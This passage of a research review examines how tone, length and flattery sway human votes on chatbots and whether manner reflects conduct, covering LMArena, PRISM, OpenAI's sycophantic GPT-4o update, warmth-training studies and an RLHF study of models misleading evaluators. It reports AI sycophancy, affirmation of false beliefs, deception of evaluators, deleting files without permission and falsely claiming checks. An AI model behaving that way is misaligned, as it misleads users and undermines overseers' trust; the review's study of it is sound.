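In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) through "neutral" (calm and factual) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful). Its instructions were to classify only the chatbot's style, language and emotional expression, and to ignore the user's messages and anything positive or negative about the subject.

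LMArena then worked out how often replies in each tone beat replies in each of the others.

| Tone of reply | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
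| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Very positive replies beat every other tone, winning 78% of the time against negative replies and 64% against neutral ones. Surprisingly, very negative replies also beat negative and neutral ones, and they did much better against cheerful replies than negative ones did.

Arena suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where people ask for abuse and are disappointed by a chatbot that holds back. The sample replies that LMArena published suggest that some negative replies may also be more accurate. One user asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the reply classed as very negative said that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. The reply was blunt but correct, and a friendlier one that played along would have been wrong.

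Arena also concludes that voters tend to prefer emotional replies, whether positive or negative, to dry factual ones. The table supports this for positive and very negative tones, but neutral replies beat mildly negative ones 64% of the time.

These win rates are not adjusted for length, formatting or which model wrote the reply. LMArena noticed that recent models were more emotionally expressive than older ones. If recent models also give better answers, cheerful replies will win often even if voters ignore tone. The regression controls for differences between models, and its coefficients for tone were small.

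| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting in the regression | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The coefficient for very positive tone was about a third smaller when the regression included length and formatting, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is associated with the length and formatting of enthusiastic replies. Emojis made almost no difference when the regression included tone.

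Small coefficients can still change a ranking when many models have similar scores. After the adjustment for style, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version of Llama to optimise for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results for public review, added the publicly released version to the site, and changed its policies. The adjustment therefore lowered the rank of a model that Meta had tuned to please voters, although this doesn't show how much of the model's appeal came from tone.

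### What Arena adjusts for now

LMArena announced in April 2025 that it would soon add the tone adjustment to every category of the leaderboard, but the adjustment doesn't seem to have become a standard part of the scores. According to Huang and colleagues, the default view has adjusted for style since May 2025, and the style features are length, headers, lists and bold text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't mention tone or emojis.

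According to its changelog, Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its regression to adjust for each bias. The changelog doesn't give the cause of the second bias, which could be that people get used to one company's style or that models continue more smoothly from text that a related model wrote.

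In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting for style when ranking chatbots that search the web and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them first. A coefficient estimated in one kind of conversation may therefore be wrong for another. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, which controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

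### Ratings in the PRISM dataset

Unlike Arena's votes, PRISM, the public dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed, includes information about what participants thought they were looking for. It records how much seven attributes of a response mattered to each of them. Participants had about six conversations each. In the first turn of a conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

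Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with the others in the same conversation, so neither the prompt nor a generous rater could explain the differences in ratings. They also controlled for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, with the other features held constant.

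| Feature of the answer | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | 0.09 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Chen and colleagues measured "coherence" by counting three defects: stopping mid-sentence, inventing further turns of the dialogue, and repeating the same strings of words. This is much narrower than surface coherence and has nothing to do with whether the reasoning holds together. About 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence because the models had hit a length limit, while each of the other defects appeared in under 2%. The figure of 1.58 therefore mainly reflects people's preference for finished answers over unfinished ones. It can't show how they respond to a well-organised argument.

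Positive sentiment had almost no association with ratings. This conflicts less than it seems to with the win rates on Arena, because Arena's coefficients for tone were also small once the regression included length and formatting. The measures also differ. Chen and colleagues used a program that scores the words in a text by fixed rules, so an answer about a happy subject can score as positive even if it's written drily. They counted validation by searching for set phrases such as "great question" and "I completely understand", so they wouldn't have counted the opening of the warm café answer, "That sounds like a hard position to be in".

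PRISM's conversations, which date from late 2023, were also different. The median answer was only 57 words long, which left less room for effusiveness than recent models have. Most of the conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic, and a cheerful tone may be less welcome in an argument about abortion than in an answer to a casual question.

Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, so differences in ability between models can't explain which answer they preferred. Longer answers still scored higher (1.84 points per standard deviation), as did answers without defects (0.83), though both effects were much smaller than in the first turn.

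#### What people say they want

People rated helpfulness and factual accuracy as most important, at 90 and 89 out of 100. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they cared more about an attribute also gave more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. On average, they didn't. A difference of one standard deviation in stated importance was associated with a 0.09-point change in the weight, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

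This is more likely due to a fault in the text features than to people not knowing what influenced their ratings, as happened with the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. The feature meant to represent factual accuracy was the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people thought an answer was. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about an attribute did give higher ratings to models that others had found strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 points.

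People's choices were also fairly consistent with the preferences they had stated in concrete terms. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length in their other conversations. Researchers studying whether someone likes warm answers may therefore learn more by asking about specific features, such as sympathetic openings or exclamation marks, than by asking how much the person values kindness.

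Participants also rated their favourite first answer in each conversation on the seven attributes. One of these, whether the response was safe and did not risk harm, comes close to a judgement of character. Of the 12 features, the absence of defects had the strongest association with perceived safety, while cautious wording had practically none. Even the strongest association was tiny (0.04 in standardised units), so it is only weak evidence that an absence of defects makes an answer seem safe. It could also reflect a reasonable worry about answers that break off before a closing warning.

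### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's two public accounts describe in unusual detail what can happen when a developer relies on whether users like a model.

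The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, but focused too much on short-term feedback. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI has a model write many responses, scores them with several reward signals, and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated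 the effect of the thumbs ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about the new version:

| Source of evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers who spent time with the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
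| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the signals from users were positive, and later said this was the wrong call. The trial had measured thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use, none of which can show whether a user got good advice or just pleasant advice.

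The change in tone that bothered some testers was a real sign of a change in the model's conduct, which suggests that manner can inform judgement as well as distort it. The episode doesn't show that experts' impressions are generally better than users' votes, however. The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such doubts turn out to be groundless. The testers also had an advantage over ordinary voters, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and spent a long time with it.

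An adjustment for cheerfulness wouldn't have solved the problem either. A model that fuels a user's anger may write in an angry tone, which a classifier like LMArena's would probably label negative. The model's worst replies all agreed with the user, and nobody can detect that from the reply alone.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good.

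### Why a preference is not a rating of character

Suppose the friend with the café shows her plan to two models. One praises it, and the other points out that it omits two large costs. If she votes for the praise, her vote accurately records her preference, but it isn't evidence that the model she chose is honest. If the praise was empty, her vote rewarded dishonesty. Someone else might vote for the critical answer because it was more useful, without forming any view of the model's character.

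Arena voters usually have little reason to think about character. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, 26% of prompts involved coding, 7% mathematics and 12% creative writing. A voter who chooses a response because its code runs learns something about the AI's ability, but perhaps nothing about its benevolence or integrity.

Judging character requires seeing behaviour across many situations. A leaderboard score averages over thousands of conversations, but each voter sees only their own, so a model that tells every user what they want to hear can win all their votes. Even a visitor who stayed on Arena for a long time didn't necessarily get to know one model, because the site drew a new pair of models after each vote. If the vote had a winner, both new models continued from the winning answer.

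Arena now measures some kinds of conduct separately from votes. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy. Its Alignment Index, from October 2026, covers 90,000 sessions in which 27 models worked as agents. The index measures failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have done checks. People who vote for the better of two answers may have no way to notice these false claims.

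### Why the associations may mislead

The coefficients in this section measure associations with votes, and none comes from an experiment with matched versions. At least three explanations other than an effect of tone could produce the same association between tone and winning.

A reply's tone may be correlated with its quality. LMArena's published example of a negative tone corrected the user's wording of a riddle about how many sisters a girl has, then answered seven when the answer is one. A voter who rejected it may have objected to the mistake rather than the rudeness. If 60% of cheerful replies and 40% of neutral ones are correct, and voters choose the correct reply when there is only one and pick at random otherwise, cheerful replies will win 60% of the time even though voters ignore tone. Estimating each model's overall strength doesn't remove this problem, because a model's replies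 can be both more cheerful and more accurate on questions that are easy for it.

The prompt can also affect both the tone and the vote. Someone who writes "Roast me" is asking for a harsh reply and is more likely to enjoy one. A single coefficient for harshness averages these users with people who wanted comfort, so it may describe neither group. In PRISM, length mattered more when people wrote long prompts or discussed controversial topics.

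Finally, style can be part of what makes an answer good. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better. In the second round of their study, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to train it. The median answer from one agent's chatbot grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit to NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35, even after the adjustment for length and formatting. The longer answers may have contained more useful information, the training may have improved the chatbot in other ways, or the adjustment may have been too weak. Whether to subtract the effect of length in such a case depends on what the score is for. Li and colleagues acknowledged this kind of problem when they introduced style control, and said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

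## Whether a good impression matches the model's behaviour

Votes and ratings measure which manner people like, but not whether a model with that manner behaves well. Testing that requires a separate measure of conduct, such as questions with known answers, or disputes in which the user is at fault and a good adviser would say so. In the lens model, how well manner predicts conduct is called cue validity. Researchers have mostly studied it by changing a model's tone, its willingness to flatter or its training, and measuring the effect on its conduct or on people's opinion of it.

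### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether models make more mistakes after being trained to sound warm. They used Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, so the term describes users' impressions rather than the model's actual intentions.

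The researchers started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, spread evenly across types of request such as facts, advice and creative writing. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. They then fine-tuned each model on the warm replies, which means they trained it further to write more like them. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

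| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. The average rise was 7.43 percentage points in a regression that controlled for the model and the test. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models under the worst conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives an example of a warm model's mistakes. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, the model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

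Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

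This last test is the most informative about character because each model answered the same questions with and without the user's suggestion. A model that gets a trivia question wrong may not know the answer, which isn't dishonest. But a model that answers "Paris" when the user has no opinion and "London" when the user suggests London has given a wrong answer when it could have given the right one.

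### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

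In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations doesn't necessarily cause errors. The comparison doesn't fully isolate warmth, because the cold examples also taught the models to state an answer plainly, and the researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

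Instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm, although performance fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study lacked a crucial control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size and trained versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 on either the original replies or warm ones. Averaged over the three models and over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, accuracy fell by about 6 points with either set of replies. They attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the tests, which were mostly single questions.

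This seems to contradict the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of chats and didn't get worse. Model size and the amount of training may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of their larger models, and their smallest model was the one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models were both about as small as that one and had far more training. Heavy fine-tuning of any kind may harm a small model, while light fine-tuning may harm a larger model only if the examples are warm. Neither study tested this, because neither trained a large model on the original replies.

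Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one whose tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with users pressing for agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. With these examples, even training on the uniformly warm replies left accuracy on TruthfulQA unchanged in two models and lowered it by only 2 points in the third.

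Shi and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, a test that elicits what a model believes, pressures it to say something else, and checks whether the two answers conflict.

| Model | Honesty score before training | After uniformly warm training | After training with tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

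All three models scored lower on honesty after training on uniformly warm replies, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But the test has only 125 items, so Qwen's 9-point drop could easily be due to chance. The scores were also erratic. In the experiment with long chats, Qwen's honesty score doubled regardless of the replies' tone, and all three models scored higher after training on warm replies than after training on the original ones.

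Every model scored better on honesty when trained to match its tone to the task than when trained to be uniformly warm. Tone may not be the cause, since a firm reply to someone who wants agreement also shows the model how to disagree. Llama improved only modestly on a separate test of sycophancy, giving the non-sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time after this training, compared with 3.7% before.

Together, the two studies show that training a model to be warm in every reply can make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with false beliefs, but how much of this is due to warmth itself is still in dispute. Neither shows that all warmth is harmful, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't claim that every way of producing warmth would have these effects. Their 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, but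 the published title says only that such training "can" do so.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often use warm language when they are avoiding disagreement, so a model that learns the language may also learn to avoid disagreement. If so, examples of people who are warm but still disagree, such as skilled therapists, might teach a model warmth without also teaching it to avoid disagreement. They leave open whether this would work.

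### Where manner does predict conduct

A warm manner was associated with better behaviour in at least one kind of task. On CounselBench, which scores replies to people seeking emotional support, training on warm chats raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.55 to 4.49, while Qwen's barely changed. Training on the original chats lowered all three scores. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and it may have scored replies higher for sympathetic phrases regardless of the quality of the advice.

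In other tasks, the effect of warmth depended on the model. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama the warm instructions from the earlier study. Llama's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the long, detailed instructions helped it reason, but its score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o-mini's score on the same mathematics problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as its instructions became warmer. It did best on trivia when instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Warmth is therefore not a consistent guide even to a model's accuracy. People could learn more from whether a model's tone suits the request than from how warm it is on average.

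Length is a slightly better cue. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, the error rate was 0.32 percentage points lower for each extra 100 characters. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had about 80 more words than the short ones, or roughly 500 characters. If the same relation held there, readers had reason to be only about 1.5 percentage points more confident in the long explanations.

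A cue's validity can also differ between versions of a single model and across different models. Warmth training made GPT-4o less accurate, but the warm GPT-4o still made fewer errors than the original Llama-8b, so someone who trusted the warmer of those two would have chosen the more accurate model. Raters usually compare models from different developers. Experiments on one model at a time can't show whether warmth goes with good or bad conduct across those models, because that depends on what else the developers who train for warmth also train for.

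### How people rate an adviser that flatters them

People may enjoy flattery even though it is a fault in a model's behaviour, so it is a hard test for ratings of character. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was in 11 models. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

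The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong, written in either a neutral, machine-like style or a warm, informal one. In the second, 801 people read the neutral-style replies, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat each person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

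Participants also rated their "moral trust" in the adviser. According to the 2025 preprint, this scale covers whether the adviser is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and has integrity and goodwill. It comes closer to rating character than most trust scales in chatbot research do. The table shows how much a flattering reply changed the ratings, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying style | Imagined dispute, varying label | Real conflict |
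|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thought the flattering adviser had more integrity and was more truthful than the critical one. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint reports that they described the critical adviser this way about as often. In the imagined disputes, where a crowd had already decided who was at fault, people gave higher character ratings to the less deserving adviser.

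Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply did so, compared with 75% of the others. For real conflicts, the experiment recorded what people intended to do but not whether they later apologised.

The results from real conflicts are weaker evidence that people misjudged the adviser. No crowd had judged these conflicts, and the critical chatbot had instructions to condemn the user's actions whatever they were. If the user had behaved well, the critical chatbot was the unfair one, and it was reasonable to trust it less. Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral adviser, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show how much flattery raised trust or how much criticism lowered it.

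The first experiment varied tone separately from conduct, which few studies do. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, and no significant overall effect on their ratings of the adviser. People placed more moral trust in the adviser when it flattered them, but this advantage was 0.57 points smaller in the warm style than in the neutral one, which would nearly cancel it. An adviser that criticises people warmly may therefore seem about as honest as one that flatters them, although the estimate is imprecise and its confidence interval reaches zero.

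Whether people believed a human or an AI had written the reply affected their moral trust more than flattery did. Those who believed a human had written it gave it 1.09 points more moral trust. Flattery had a larger effect on every other outcome, such as ratings of the reply's quality, which were only 0.64 points higher when people believed a human had written it. Flattery swayed people no less when they thought it came from an AI, even though they trusted the AI less.

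Flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. Readers who looked for this could have told the advisers apart better than by judging which one seemed honest.

This study comes closest to comparing ratings of character with conduct, but it used only two advisers, which the experimenters designed to be opposites. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor the two studies of warmth correlated people's ratings of many models' character with how each model behaved. In the lens model, this correlation is called achievement, and it measures how accurate the ratings are. We therefore know that ratings can be wrong about flattery, but not how often they are wrong about the models people actually choose between.

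### Training on human approval

If raters approve of answers that merely look good, a model that learns from their approval may get better at making its answers look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

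The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used two reward signals for the question-answering model, a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena and a specific one learned from people's judgements of similar answers. They rewarded the programming model for any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had found that their evaluators mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

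Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Most of the 35 people who judged answers said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 who judged programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering.

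| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The outputs hardly became more correct, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for questions when the model was trained with the specific reward, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. Evaluators' comments mentioned selective or invented evidence and arguments that were consistent but untrue. Readers take a consistent argument as a sign of competence, but the training appears to have made that sign less reliable.

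Later work has put the finding in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a blog version of the critique, they call their evidence partial but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. In their post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, they say the results are little evidence about whether standard training on annotators' feedback makes models misleading.

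The criticism is mainly about how the models were trained. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study may still show that a model can produce errors that careful people miss under time pressure, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. The 2024 models were also small and are now old. OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update is better evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model worse, although OpenAI did not isolate the cause either.

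### Who judges the conduct

The studies of warmth and flattery measured conduct mostly with automated tests, and people checked samples. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 439,792 answers. GPT-4o marked the answers on their four main tests, and people marked 470 outputs to check its judgements. Cheng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to decide whether a reply endorsed the user's actions. It agreed well with human annotators about explicit approval and disapproval, but not about replies that were neutral or only implied approval, so the researchers left those out of their main results. On general advice questions, this left a median of 885 usable replies per model out of 3,027.

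A model that grades other models' answers can have the same weaknesses as human raters. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 preferred a fluent false answer to a clumsily written true one. The risk is smaller when the grader can compare the response with a known answer, as on TriviaQA, than when it scores empathy or the quality of medical reasoning.

Tests can also miss a fault because they don't include the situations in which it appears. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusals. The largest differences appeared only when a user was sad or had already suggested a wrong answer, and a list of plain questions doesn't include those situations.

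## Designing a rating study that separates manner from character

Cheng and colleagues could tell when raters had misjudged an adviser because a crowd had already decided who was at fault in each imagined dispute. Few studies of how people see AI include a separate measure of the AI's conduct, and many change what the model says when they change its manner. A study that separates manner from character has to control both the model's manner and its conduct. The seven steps below combine methods from different studies, and none of the studies described so far has used them all.

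### 1. Define the trait by conduct

Researchers should first write down what a model must do to count as honest, without mentioning how its replies sound. In the café example, an honest model tells anyone who asks that the plan omits two large costs. A deceptive model tells the user about the costs and then tells the friend that her figures are complete. Its answer to the user shows that it had noticed the costs, whereas a model that misses them in both conversations is mistaken rather than deceptive.

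A carelessly defined scale can let one quality affect the score for another. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, had a language model score responses for coherence. They told it to ignore factual accuracy, but their description of the top score ruled out invented facts. They later corrected the description and had another model rescore 960 responses, of which 872 got the top score. A scale that gives nearly every response full marks can't separate good responses from bad ones. Trying a scale on a few dozen replies first would help researchers catch both problems.

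### 2. Collect behaviour from several situations

The situations should include some in which honesty is difficult or unwelcome, such as when the user is sad, has already stated a wrong answer or wants praise. In *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, Kim, Bowler and Gatys generated 21,000 five-turn conversations between four chatbots and another model that played the user. The chatbots expressed empathy more than twice as often when the simulated user was emotionally vulnerable. The researchers also found that opening messages written by a language model without human examples differed from human ones and could change the results, so people should write the situations or at least the examples.

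Raters then need to see enough of this behaviour to judge it. If every rater sees only one reply, the study measures how people guess. Researchers could give some raters a single reply and others a short record of what the model told both the user and the friend, which would show how much the extra evidence improves raters' judgement.

### 3. Write matched versions

Each reply needs versions that vary coherence, tone and signs of aliveness independently. Two levels of each give eight versions, and writing them for both an honest and a deceptive reply gives 16 texts per situation.

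| Feature | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Surface coherence | The points come in a jumbled order with clumsy links | The same points come in a logical order |
| Emotional tone | The reply goes straight to the advice | The reply opens with "That sounds like a hard position to be in" |
| Signs of aliveness | The model has no name and replies at a constant speed | The model has a human name and replies at varying speeds |

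Signs of aliveness are the hardest to vary. In Kang and colleagues' survey, self-reflection and expressed emotion did most to make text seem conscious, but a model that says it feels uneasy is making a claim that may be false. Giving the model a name and a natural pace avoids this problem, though it may do little to make the model seem conscious. Researchers who want the stronger cue can add a third level in which the model claims to have feelings, and should analyse it as a change in conduct as well as manner. Kim and colleagues' definitions are useful because they separate claims about the model's own inner states from empathy with the user.

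Changing tone without changing meaning is also difficult. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) instructs a language model to write a warm and a cold version of a text, keeping every idea and argument in both. It sensibly varies readability in a separate pair. But its guidelines for the warm version also call for "hopeful perspectives", and adding a hopeful perspective to advice about a failing café changes the advice.

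Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to write its warm versions as if they came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. Such a role can change more than tone. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered each of about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But as a friend, GPT-5.6 agreed more with the user's view of events and other people than it did by default (by 0.21 standard deviations), and as a therapist it agreed less (by 0.10). GPT-5.6 wrote these replies from scratch, so a rewrite with instructions to keep the facts might change less.

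Trying to remove a sign of aliveness can also have side effects. Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt to stop GPT-4.1-mini from claiming inner states, personhood or a relationship with the user, without changing its empathy. The claims became rarer, but the share of replies showing empathy rose by 8 percentage points and the share acknowledging the model's limitations rose by about 13. A prompt they refined with an automated method kept both shares close to their original levels but made the model show less curiosity about the user.

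### 4. Check that the content stayed fixed

Before collecting ratings, researchers can list the facts, recommendations, warnings, admissions of doubt and claims about the AI itself in each reply. At least two people who don't know the hypothesis then mark whether each item appears in every version, and how strongly. For example, "the café will probably fail" is a stronger warning than "the café may face some challenges."

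*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) offers a precedent for checking and controlling rewrites. Three annotators checked whether each of 540 revised messages from online discussions followed its instructions, fitted the conversation and kept to the same target, and they largely agreed. The study also included a light paraphrase as a control. A rating study needs a similar control, because a model that rewrites a reply to add warmth may also fix its grammar. If only the warm version has been rewritten, raters may be responding to the better grammar.

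Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They have a model rewrite a plain reply as warm, then rewrite the warm version as plain, and compare the two rewrites:

effect of warmth = score(warm rewrite) − score(plain rewrite of the warm rewrite)

Both texts have now been through the model, so the changes it makes every time cancel out. To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They scored the reviews with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a text. The first letter should not have affected the scores. But GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked, so when the researchers compared originals with single rewrites, starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero.

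Rewriting errors cancel only if the unintended changes are about the same in both directions and don't alter the effect of the feature under study. Rewriting for warmth may break the first condition, because a model that softens a warning to sound kind may not restore the warning when it removes the kindness. Even when both conditions hold, the errors cancel only on average over many texts, so any one pair may still differ in content. Reber and colleagues tested reward models, not human raters.

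Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar sequence, perhaps for convenience, when they made their cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. They reviewed 100 rewritten replies to check that GPT-4o had done the task, which is less strict than comparing every claim.

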